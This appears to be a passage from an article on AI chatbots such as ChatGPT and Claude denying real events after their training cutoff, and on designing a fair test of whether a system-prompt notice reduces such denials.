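By November 9, 2026, Anthropic's most recent models were Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The prompt published that day for Opus 5, a 2026 model, still included the neutrality rule. OpenAI's newest widely available model, GPT-6 Astra, has a cutoff of April 30, 2026.

The publicized denials by ChatGPT and Claude date from April 2026 or earlier. This could mean that the problem has become rarer, but newer models would correctly answer questions about the best-known cases even if their developers had fixed nothing. For example, GPT-6 Astra's training text covers the period of the events involving Leo, Takaichi and Maduro's capture, so questions about them mostly test its memory.

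A fair test needs events from after the model's cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, the suspension of Fable 5 in June would be a good one. It was real and well documented, but a model with no record of it might treat it as implausible because the company withdrew its newest product three days after release. Researchers could also use the suspension to test Anthropic's notice. They could ask Opus 5 about it through the API with search off, many times with the notice in the prompt and equally often without it. The difference in the number of denials would measure how much the notice helps. Nobody appears to have published such a test of either the notice or the neutrality rule.
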